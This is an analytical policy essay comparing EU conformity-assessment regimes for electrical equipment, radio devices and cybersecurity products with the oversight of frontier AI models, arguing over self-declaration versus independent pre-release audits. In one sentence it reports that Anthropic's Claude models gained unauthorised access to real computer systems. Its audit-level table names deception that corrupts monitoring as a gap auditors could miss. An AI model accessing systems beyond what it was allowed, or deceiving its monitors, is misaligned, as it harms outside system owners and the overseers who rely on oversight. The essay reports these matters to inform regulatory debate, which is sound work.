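Signatories must also have independent evaluators with suitable technical expertise assess the model for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which summarises the relevant appendices as part of a comparison of AI companies. The developer must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, the written reasoning it produces before answering, and the version with the fewest safeguards, since safeguards can hide a dangerous ability without removing it.

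A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, judged partly on benchmark scores. The developer can also skip it after making reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failing.

The exception for similar models is sensible enough for a minor update, though the developer makes the comparison and has an interest in the result. The exception for a failed search for evaluators is harder to defend. The code lets a developer that cannot find evaluators release the model without them, whereas under the 1989 EMC directive, a maker that had no standard to follow and could not get a competent body's report or certificate could not sell the product. Evaluators could well be scarcest for the newest and strangest risks, since few people would yet know how to test for them.

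Member states designate notified bodies, but no authority designates the external evaluators of AI models, so the developer finds and appoints them. The AI Office has held a workshop on what should make an evaluator qualified and independent, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, but this falls short of a system of accreditation.

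Outside evaluators under the code have no veto either. A notified body must refuse to certify a design that fails, whereas an evaluator who finds something alarming reports it to the developer, who decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office then scrutinises that decision and may disagree with it, but quite possibly after release.

### Why following the code is not enough

Following the Code of Practice, unlike meeting a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity. Suppose a developer has done everything in the code, but the AI Office still thinks its tests for cyberattacks were too easy. If the code were a harmonised standard, the Office would have to presume that the developer had complied with the duties the code covered, unless it could show otherwise. As things are, the developer can present its adherence to the code as evidence, but the Office doesn't have to presume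 compliance.

Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but only compliance with a standard gives them a presumption of conformity. The original Act also allowed the Commission to approve a code formally and give it general validity within the Union. The European Parliament and Council removed that power in 2026, reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission must still publish its view of whether a code is adequate. It describes the Code of Practice as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard. Companies do use the Code in that way, but the comparison is misleading because the Code does not have the same legal force.

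Developers can decline to sign the code and show compliance by other suitable methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission still uses the code when judging those methods.

Even signatories keep a lot of freedom in how they assess risk. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the research institute GovAI, finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report the risk of biological weapons, one of the better-studied dangers. It also finds that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make their results hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers also decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes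 a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. EMC law avoids most of these problems because the standard sets both the limit and the method of measurement.

### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents under Article 91. It can evaluate a model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93 it can request corrective measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

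These powers resemble market surveillance in EMC law, except that one authority covers the whole Union instead of 27 national ones. The Office has far fewer products to watch, but examining a model takes far more work than examining a lamp. The evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Earlier that month, the European Parliament and Council had promised the Office adequate resources, subject to the usual budget procedure.

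The Office evidently acts without waiting for complaints from the public. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Office has also contracted METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, to help with methods for assessing loss of control. None of this requires a developer to wait for the Office before releasing a model.

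### Article 75: a check before sale, for a few systems

Article 75(1e), part of the 2026 amendments, makes the AI Office responsible for "conformity assessments and tests" of certain AI systems before they go on the market. It covers very few systems and no models, though it could easily be mistaken for the independent check that some people want for frontier AI.

It applies only to high-risk systems that are under the Office's exclusive supervision and that Article 43 requires a third party to assess.

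The Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. Exceptions apply to AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and to some systems provided by police, border authorities and banks. The Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

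With regulated products excluded, almost the only systems in the first group that still need a third party are biometric ones whose maker has not fully applied the standards. (The exclusion does not extend to the platforms and search engines, but few of them contain a lift or a medical device.)

A frontier developer might launch two products built on its own model, an app that reads customers' emotions from their faces and a program that ranks CVs, along with a new frontier model. If the developer has no harmonised standard to follow, the app needs a third-party assessment, and the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Office supervises the CV-ranking program, but the developer assesses it alone under internal control. Article 75(1e) does not cover the new frontier model, however dangerous it may be.

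Under the adopted text, the Commission "shall entrust" the assessment of the app to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The Office doesn't carry it out itself, although Schwab and colleagues say it does. The Commission can immediately dismiss a body that performs badly. The provider pays the notified body directly but apparently has no say in which one it gets, whereas under EMC law the maker both chooses and pays the body. Nothing in the arrangement would prevent legislators from extending it to models.

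### Rules elsewhere

Self-assessment is common outside the EU too. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with provisions that offer a choice counted in both groups. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, impose a duty on the company that built the model. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but not to obtain an outside assessment before release. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is broadly similar. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reviewed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety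 and Governance* and found most weaker on verification and compliance than on setting up institutions.

### The three EU regimes side by side

The table gives the position in late 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems are those that will apply from December 2027 and August 2028.

| | EMC | High-risk AI systems | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirement** | Limit emissions; have adequate immunity | Manage risks; meet requirements on data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
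| **Standard** | Harmonised standards for most ordinary products | One harmonised standard, on quality management; others in development | None, and none requested by October 2026; a voluntary code without a presumption of conformity |
| **Assessor before sale** | The maker; a notified body if the maker wishes | The provider for most Annex III purposes; a notified body for biometrics unless standards have been applied; the product's own procedure for AI in regulated products | The developer; under the code, outside evaluators as well, with two exceptions |
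| **Mark** | CE | CE | None |
| **Later checks** | National market surveillance authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | The AI Office, which can demand documents, run evaluations and request corrective measures |

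## The case for letting developers declare their own conformity

EU law already leaves most of the assessment of a frontier model to its developer, and supporters of self-declaration want to keep it that way. They argue that the developer knows the model best, has the equipment to test it and is responsible for any harm the model causes. In their view, outside approval would add expense and delay but little knowledge, and the authorities can still check the model after its release.

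Industry groups opposed compulsory outside checks while experts were drafting the Code of Practice. CCIA Europe (2024), which represents technology companies, complained that mandatory third-party assessment was among the measures "already explicitly rejected by EU co-legislators" during the AI Act negotiations. Elias Papadopoulos of the lobby group DOT Europe told Euronews (2025) that the requirement had unfortunately remained in a later draft, although it was "not an obligation in the AI Act itself". They were right about the Act, but their objection is to who made the rule. It would no longer apply if legislators wrote an outside check into the law, so the arguments about knowledge, cost and incentives matter more.

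### What the developer knows

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, argues in a report on third-party assessment that internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". EU legislators said much the same about manufacturers of electrical equipment. Someone who helped train a model knows what data went into it and where earlier versions failed, while an outsider has to learn this from documents and a limited period of access.

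Repeating a developer's test also takes a lot of work. According to the Forum, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts, the scoring rules, time and computing power, and the model's answers will still vary from run to run. Some methods are trade secrets. Few organisations can do this work securely and well, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards. The Forum concludes that outside assessment can complement internal work but can't replace it, and says developers choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders. Similarly, EMC law makes it optional for manufacturers to involve a notified body.

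Certifiers' inexperience was also one of EU legislators' reasons for letting most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. But in the EU AI Act's *Recital 125*, they limited third-party assessment only "at least in an initial phase". This is an argument for waiting, and it should weaken as certifiers learn. It is also slightly circular, because certifiers learn largely by certifying. (The recital is about systems such as the CV-ranking program, so it applies to frontier models only by analogy.)

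The argument from knowledge is weakest where the danger lies outside the developer's field. The mixer company's engineers understand both the motor and the interference it causes, whereas an AI company's engineers understand their model but may know very little about growing pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that outsiders may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, and some of the worst risks lie in those areas.

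### Cost, delay and blame

People interviewed for the European Commission's 2023 evaluation of EMC law said that a notified body typically adds €5,000 to €20,000 to the cost of assessing a product. The tests themselves cost about €15,000 on average. A maker could test in-house, but a small chamber, with three metres between product and antenna, costs at least €1 million, and a ten-metre chamber can cost four or five times as much. Generally only large companies have their own. The rest hire a laboratory, so for them a notified body is a second outsider, paid to review the first one's results. Several firms gave this as their reason for avoiding notified bodies. (These are rough figures. At the quoted laboratory rates of €800 to €1,500 a day, €15,000 buys between ten and nineteen days of testing, which seems a lot for one product.)

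The directive accounts for only a small part of what makers spend on electromagnetic compatibility (EMC). Of 38 respondents, 23 put the cost of EMC compliance at 5 to 15% of total production costs. But the Commission's interviewees and experts estimated that at least 80% of EMC costs would arise anyway, because makers want their products to work. On those numbers, the directive adds at most 1 to 3% to production costs. The figure is low partly because the directive lets makers assess their own products.

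The financial argument doesn't carry over well to frontier AI. A fee of €20,000 can hurt a small appliance maker. A proper evaluation of a frontier model surely costs far more, but so does the rest of the model's development. The obligations Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* would apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

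Delay is a more serious problem, because a model can lose its place at the frontier within months. In 2026 the US government planned to ask developers for early access to certain models, before the models went to other trusted partners. A draft order in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order set the limit at 30. It also ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, although the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's other actions amount to licensing in practice. The dispute over the number of days suggests that developers care a great deal about a few weeks, but it doesn't show how much the public would lose by waiting.

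Supporters of self-declaration also worry that official approval makes it less clear who is responsible, since a developer whose model does harm could cite the certificate in its defence. The law can largely prevent this. EMC law keeps the manufacturer responsible, and Anthropic proposes that compliance with a federal AI regime should give a developer no immunity or safe harbour from liability. The public might be more forgiving of an approved model than a court would be, but that is a weak reason to forgo official approval.

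### A favourable survey

Supporters of self-declaration can point out that most people who work with the EMC directive think it does its job. The European Commission surveyed them in 2020 and asked, among other things, whether the directive had reduced malfunctions caused by interference. Of the 299 who answered, 133 called it highly effective and 101 somewhat effective, or 78% in all. (By coincidence, exactly 234 people also gave a favourable answer about the free movement of goods, so the two results are easy to confuse.)

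Most of these people had a professional interest in the directive. Companies and industry associations supplied about 56% of all 458 survey responses, and laboratories another 14%. Market surveillance authorities made up less than 6%, and only five consumer associations took part.

In a separate public consultation, 40% of 848 respondents called the directive ineffective at reducing interference. This sample was also lopsided, since many respondents were radio amateurs and 210 replies used the same or very similar wording, often copied from a model answer on a German amateur radio club's website. Still, radio amateurs are among the people most likely to notice interference, whereas the manufacturers in the first survey were judging rules they have to follow.

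No one systematically measures how much interference there is, so the Commission had to rely mainly on opinions. The question also did not isolate self-declaration, so a directive with compulsory outside checks might have scored just as well. In interviews, however, companies said that assessing their own products had cut their costs.

### Who suffers when the product is bad

Customers return a washing machine that stops whenever somebody switches on a drill, so its maker has a good commercial reason to make it immune to interference, even without a directive. The maker has less reason to limit the machine's own emissions, because the radio they disrupt may belong to a neighbour. Buyers choose mainly on price, and the people the European Commission consulted did not think that a breach of EMC rules would put buyers off.

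The Commission's list of problem products fits this pattern. It includes some cheap LED lights, solar inverters and adapters that send data through household wiring, and the complaints are about their emissions. Many countries outside the EU regulate only emissions, which also makes sense if the market does much to ensure that products can withstand interference.

AI developers have the same kind of reason to make their models reliable, since customers leave if a model gives bad answers or keeps breaking down. But when a model helps a customer break into somebody else's network, the harm is much more like emissions than immunity, because the customer has got what they wanted and the victim was never a customer.

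Developers have other reasons to limit harm, including lawsuits, their reputation, the prospect of stricter laws and, in many cases, the convictions of their staff. These probably matter a lot for ordinary harms. They are less dependable for the largest ones, because no company can pay damages beyond what it owns, and competition can push even a well-meaning company to cut corners. Anthropic, writing about its compliance with California's SB 53, welcomed the law because it stops developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments "as competition intensifies". This suggests that Anthropic does not expect commercial incentives alone to keep developers to those commitments.

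A frontier model can harm outsiders even before its release. Anthropic has reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Writing on OpenAI's behalf, Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that companies should have to notify anyone whose systems their models break into and materially affect during development or testing. Both companies deserve credit for being open about the problem, but a frontier developer still seems to have less reason to protect outsiders than an appliance maker has to protect its customers.

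### From self-certification to "not enough"

One of the clearest proposals for self-declaration in AI came from a developer. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) called for a law requiring the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, certify that they were following it, and publish a summary of their tests with each new model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic opposed rigid government standards, arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months.

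Under this proposal, the developer certifies that it has followed its own rules. The mixer company's declaration is a stronger commitment because legislators wrote the requirement the mixer must meet.

Eleven months later, Anthropic wrote, "Self-assessment is not enough." Its new framework keeps the annual certification, with penalties for material misrepresentation, and adds a public risk report at least every six months. Readers of the report should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk without seeing the company's confidential information. The framework also calls for independent evaluators. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for mandatory requirements that include independent assessment.

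So two of the leading developers no longer defend self-declaration on its own. It is now harder to argue that outside assessment is impractical, because companies that would undergo it are asking for it. The arguments for self-declaration may still be sound, and large companies can have selfish reasons to favour rules that would burden smaller rivals, though both proposals exempt small developers.

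California has chosen a compromise that a supporter of self-declaration could accept. The California State Senate says that under SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, independent organisations will assess AI models and systems within a voluntary framework.

### Self-certifying an emotion-recognition system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) describes a small case of self-assessment in practice. The researchers assessed an emotion-recognition system that they had rebuilt from an art installation, in which a webcam reads a viewer's face and the film changes in response. The model sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. The researchers used a questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers six aspects of trustworthiness. They examined reliability and fairness, but for lack of time left out other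 aspects that they had also rated as medium risk.

The first version classified about 54% of faces correctly. Testing then uncovered a fault that was not apparent from its accuracy. The model barely distinguished between the four emotions, even when it picked the right one. Its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when giving each emotion equal probability would result in 25%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across the emotions, was 1.38, just below the maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39.

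The researchers enlarged the network and improved the training data, which had contained too few non-white faces. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% they needed, while confidence rose to 79% and entropy fell to 0.53. (If the two percentages cover the same answers, the model is now somewhat overconfident.)

This is good evidence for the argument from knowledge. The people who could take the system apart found and fixed the fault, which an earlier assessment based on documentation had missed. A notified body under EMC law might well have missed it too.

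But the researchers also decided on exceptions to their own assessment. Accuracy for people aged 70 and over was only 46%. The researchers still passed the system on fairness because they couldn't find more training data for that group and older people were not the installation's main audience. They reported this openly and said the system would need to be fixed for other uses. A company with a launch date could make the same decision and report it much less prominently.

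The exercise had little legal effect. As Autischer and colleagues acknowledge, the questionnaire is not a harmonised standard, so passing it brings no presumption of conformity, and it can't replace the formal procedure for an EU declaration. A provider would also need a quality management system and a system for monitoring the product after sale. Emotion recognition falls under biometrics, the one exception in Recital 125, so self-assessment would not be enough without suitable standards or common specifications.

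### What self-declaration depends on

Self-declaration needs authorities that can find a bad product and act in time. This is a weak point even for EMC, where the European Commission reported that stakeholders saw market surveillance as ineffective. A developer that doubts anyone will examine its file has less reason to prepare it carefully.

The developer must also report honestly. The ban on false statements that Anthropic proposed would cover invented test results, but it would do little about a developer that picks an easy test and describes it accurately. The developer therefore has to publish its methods and exceptions in enough detail for others to object, as the emotion-recognition researchers did.

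Above all, self-declaration needs a usable standard. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), a study of the draft AI Act, called for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts and for stronger safeguards around internal checks. Developers have struggled to apply even their own criteria. According to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, Anthropic has had continuing difficulty determining when its models cross the risk thresholds in its policy.

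People often cite the lack of a standard as an argument against outside assessors. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a plan for federal oversight, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* objected that the plan's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. That is a fair objection to requiring audits immediately, but a developer that assesses its own model needs those evaluation methods just as much as an auditor does.

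## The case for an independent check before release

Who chooses the methods for testing a model matters more when those methods are weak. An engineer who tests a mixer's electromagnetic compatibility by the standard method has little room to steer the result towards what the company wants. Somebody testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack decides which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. Those decisions can make the same model look harmless or dangerous, so supporters of an independent check conclude that the developer shouldn't make them alone.

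The strong form of this position is that an outside body should assess every frontier model before release, while the conditional form requires this only where no adequate standard exists, as with the competent bodies under the 1989 EMC directive.

### Syringes, boilers and AI models

The strong form came close to becoming European practice in early 2025, while experts were drafting the Code of Practice. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a statement from the think tank interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) asked for outside assessment before deployment by default. An independent assessor would review the developer's risk management and try to make the model produce harmful output.

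Their main argument is about discretion. They compare internal testing to setting and marking your own exam. They also point out that EU law requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers, and that the Digital Services Act requires outside scrutiny of very large online platforms every year. The platforms are the more useful precedent because the EU imposed the duty even though the technology was commercially sensitive and few organisations had experience of assessing it. Developers now say the same about frontier models.

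The statement overstates EU law by adding that it prescribes independent third parties whenever risks are "high, complex or uncertain". The AI Act itself lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Soder and Oueslati also cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as proof that companies can't police themselves, but Enron and Wirecard are odd examples because both had outside auditors. Boeing is a better example because the regulator had delegated much of the checking to the company.

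Supporters of an independent check also make an economic argument. A car maker is usually big enough to demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that buys access to a frontier model must accept the model as offered or not use it. The recruitment firm with the CV-ranking program, for example, must sign a declaration for a product built on a model it can't inspect. If nobody independent has assessed the model, every such customer must either investigate it badly or trust the developer. So self-declaration may just move some of the cost of checking to smaller companies.

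Even interface allowed an exemption for a developer that could not find a qualified assessor after a four-week search. The final code contains a similar exemption. Soder and Oueslati at least paired theirs with a plan to make it unnecessary, under which the AI Office would accredit assessors, and governments would fund new ones and build up their own testing institutes.

### Checking a model, a company and its claims

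Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe in much more detail what outside assessors would do. (The proposal isn't independent of interface's, as Soder is one of the co-authors. Others work at organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work and might also gain from more of it.)

Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. For each, they would verify (confirm that specific claims are true) and evaluate (measure or analyse the properties of a model or the company that runs it).

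Suppose a developer says its new model can't reliably break into a well-defended network, citing 47 failures in 50 trial attacks. An auditor who verifies the claim checks that the 50 trials took place, that 47 failed, and that the tested model is the one the developer is about to release. Even if all of that is true, an auditor who evaluates the model by running new trials, perhaps with better tools and more attempts per trial, might find that it succeeds in 20 of 50.

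An auditor evaluating the company's safety process asks how the company used the result to make its decision. The auditor also asks who had the power to stop the release, and whether the company set its threshold before it saw the result or raised it afterwards, for example from two successes to five once the model had scored three.

Checks of a developer's claims, its model and its process can give different answers. A developer can make a true claim about a dangerous model if the trials were too easy. It can also release a harmless model through a reckless process, and the next model may then not be harmless. The optional examination in EMC law is a review of documents, so it is closest to a check of claims.

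Brundage and colleagues think the company as a whole matters most, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the danger. A developer runs many versions at once, and one that only its staff use may have fewer safeguards than the public one. The public version can also become more dangerous when the company connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter. Thieves who copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can run it with no filters. Auditors would therefore look at the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Gaps in the records of computing power, for example, might point to an undisclosed training run.

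This proposal only partly supports the strong form. The audits would continue between releases, a new release would be one of several events that trigger a review, and findings would lapse once their assumptions no longer held. Anyone who wants a check before release can use the methods, but has to add a rule that the developer must wait for the result before releasing.

### Four levels of assurance

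How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditors see and for how long. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels and stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | Rough cost | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Output from several versions of the model, with filters on and off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
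| **2. Moderate** | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| **3. High** | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
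| **4. Very high** | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the two highest levels might follow in 2027 if somebody invested heavily in the necessary technology.

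Cost is a minor obstacle, since a million dollars is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual AI revenue at which Anthropic's proposed obligations would begin. Time is a larger one. A short level 1 audit might fit within the 30 days of early access in the US executive order, but a level 2 audit could not. A pre-release check that starts when the model is finished would therefore tend to stay at level 1, where auditors accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. To get past level 1, they would have to start work before training ends and continue with the company from one model to the next.

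There is some evidence that even short checks help. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Outsiders can therefore find faults that the developer missed, though these tests don't show what share of the faults they find. The tests were also voluntary. In late 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user and depended on the companies' goodwill for anything further.

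### Radio equipment and the conditional rule

EU legislators dropped the conditional rule from EMC law in 2004 but still use it elsewhere. It applies to radio equipment under *Directive 2014/53/EU* (2014), which they adopted seven weeks after the current EMC directive, and more recently to biometric AI systems.

Under Article 17, the maker of a wireless baby monitor can declare for itself that the product meets the electrical safety and EMC requirements, whether or not it has applied a standard. It must have applied harmonised standards to do the same for efficient use of the radio spectrum, and for additional requirements such as cybersecurity that apply only to certain equipment. If it has applied them only in part, or none exist, it needs a notified body for those requirements, which either examines the design or approves the maker's whole quality system.

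Severity can't fully explain this split, because a maker with no standard to follow can vouch for the monitor's electrical safety but not for its use of the spectrum. Still, the rule is easy to apply. A maker can look up whether a standard exists and knows whether it has followed it.

It is harder to settle whether the standard is any good, a question that came up in 2025. New cybersecurity requirements were due to apply to internet-connected radio equipment from 1 August, and the European standards bodies had written three standards for them, the EN 18031 series. The European Commission accepted all three with restrictions in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138*, adopted on 28 January.

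The standards permitted products whose users need not set a password. The Commission decided that such products would get no presumption of conformity. Toys and childcare equipment would lose it too if their access controls left parents or guardians without control. For equipment that handles virtual money, the standard offered four ways of securing software updates, and the Commission found none of them sufficient alone. (It also stated that the explanatory passages in the standards confer no presumption, which costs makers nothing, as those passages contain no specifications.)

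According to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024*, the maker of a baby monitor can declare compliance alone if the monitor requires a password and gives parents control, and the maker has otherwise applied the standard. If parents can skip the password, the maker needs a notified body. A device that handles money and falls under the clause on updates needs one regardless of its design. When the Commission wrote the guidance, 24 notified bodies were competent to do this work.

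The restrictions matter for AI because developers would surely help write any standard for frontier models. Under a rule that asks only whether a standard exists, a lenient standard would free them from outside checks. In this case, a public authority read the standards, removed the presumption where they were too weak and left the rest alone. An authority could do the same with a future AI standard that was sound on protecting a model's weights but poor on testing for help with biological weapons. The Commission had an easy job with the passwords, because anyone can see that a product without one is insecure. It would be much harder to tell from the text of a standard that a test for dangerous abilities is too easy.

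### The classes of the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software products more widely. It has been in force since 10 December 2024, and as adopted it applies most of its requirements from 11 December 2027. Under the European Union's *Article 32 Conformity assessment procedures for products with digital elements* (2024), the role of outsiders grows with the importance of the product:

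- Makers of ordinary products, such as a simple photo editor, can assess them alone.
- Makers of "important" products in class I, such as web browsers and password managers, can do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent.
- Makers of "important" products in class II, such as firewalls, need an outside assessment even if they have followed a standard.
- Makers of "critical" products, such as smartcards, may have to obtain a European cybersecurity certificate. Until the Commission requires one, the rules for class II apply.

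So the Act uses self-declaration, the conditional form and the strong form side by side. The European Commission (2025) issued a further regulation in December 2025 on which products belong in the important and critical categories, because a great deal now depends on a product's category. Under the European Union's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures*, a notified body examines the maker's processes for handling security flaws as well as the product's design, which is a small step towards auditing the company.

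The AI Act does not require an outside assessment of a frontier model itself, even if the model could help criminals break into many password managers. Supporters of an independent check can reasonably ask why, since a password manager needs such an assessment if its maker has no standard to follow.

### The 1989 rule applied to a frontier model

Suppose legislators copied the 1989 EMC rule into the AI Act, and a developer has just finished training a frontier model.

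The developer first checks whether each of its duties under Article 55 has a harmonised standard. None does, and the Code of Practice can't serve as one because it gives no presumption of conformity. The developer therefore can't release the model on the basis of self-declaration alone.

Next, the developer prepares a file that describes the model, sets out what it did to meet each duty and explains why that was enough. The radio directive requires makers to confirm compliance "in all possible configurations". This isn't feasible for a frontier model, so the developer would have to choose a worst case and defend that choice in the file.

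The developer then takes the file to an outside body. If the body accepts the argument, it issues a report or certificate. The developer adds this to the file, signs a declaration that the model matches the one described in the file, and releases the model. If the body doesn't accept the argument, the file remains incomplete and the developer can't lawfully release the model.

The developer would also gain a presumption of compliance, which it can't get today. In 1989 the Council of the European Communities told member states to presume that equipment met the requirements if it had a competent body's report or certificate, just as they did for equipment that followed a standard.

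For now, this gives the same result as the strong form, since without a standard every frontier model needs an outside check. They diverge once standards arrive. If the Commission accepted a good standard for protecting model weights, a version modelled on the radio directive would let the developer declare compliance on that point and go to an outside body for the rest. The strong form would still send everything to the outside body. The conditional form thus gives developers a reason to help produce standards quickly. (It gives them a reason to make the standards lenient as well, so somebody has to be willing to restrict them.)

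A sudden switch to independent checks could block releases simply because too few bodies were ready to carry them out. The Council of the European Communities faced a similar problem in 1989 and let equipment without a standard stay under existing national rules until the end of 1992 at the latest. Legislators could likewise put an expiry date on the code's exemption for developers that search for an independent evaluator and fail to find one.

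### What an assessor without a standard can judge

One objection is that, without a standard to measure by, the assessor can only set its own opinion against the developer's.

But competent bodies faced this difficulty in every case they reviewed. They had to judge whether the maker's reasoning showed that the product met the essential requirements. An annex to the 1989 directive gave them some help by naming twelve kinds of equipment whose use a product must not hinder, from domestic radios to medical apparatus and aircraft radio. A body reviewing the mixer could use the list to ask why the company had considered only the neighbour's radio.

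Radio equipment law still works this way. The maker must supply a risk analysis and evidence that its design is adequate, and the notified body judges these against the essential requirements. Under the current consolidated directive (European Union, 2024), the body must refuse a certificate if the requirements are not met, and member states must provide a way to appeal its decisions.

For AI, the equivalent of the maker's reasoning is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a developer argues that its model gives novices no real help in growing a dangerous pathogen. In a trial with harmless microbes, four out of ten novices succeeded with the model and two out of ten succeeded with only a search engine, and the developer attributes the difference to chance. Even without an official limit, an assessor could see that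 a trial with twenty people is too small to tell whether the difference is due to chance or the model doubles a novice's success rate. The assessor could also ask whether the novices used a version with its safeguards switched off.

This answer doesn't help when the evidence is good but the result is uncomfortable. If a large, careful trial showed that the model raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, the AI Act contains no figure for judging whether that was acceptable. Competent bodies faced a milder version of this problem because they could compare a new product with similar ones that did have standards. The 1989 directive defined adequate immunity partly by the disturbance that standard-compliant equipment produces. Frontier AI has no similar products with standards to compare against, and Brundage and colleagues themselves say that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards.

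At present, the developer decides at every release how much risk the public should bear. With an independent check, an outside body would end up making that decision. It is arguably a matter for legislators, but an outside body would at least have no product to sell.

### "Where appropriate"

Governments and developers have recently endorsed outside evaluation in much vaguer terms. On 9 November 2026 a group of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of frontier models commit to supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The text doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, or whether the evaluation should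 come before release.

A more general passage commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. This commitment is stronger on paper, but the signatories have yet to develop the common technical standards they plan for frontier models.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, lists six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's version from the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI, leaving nine states and nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed,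 and that the French safety group CeSIA had complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

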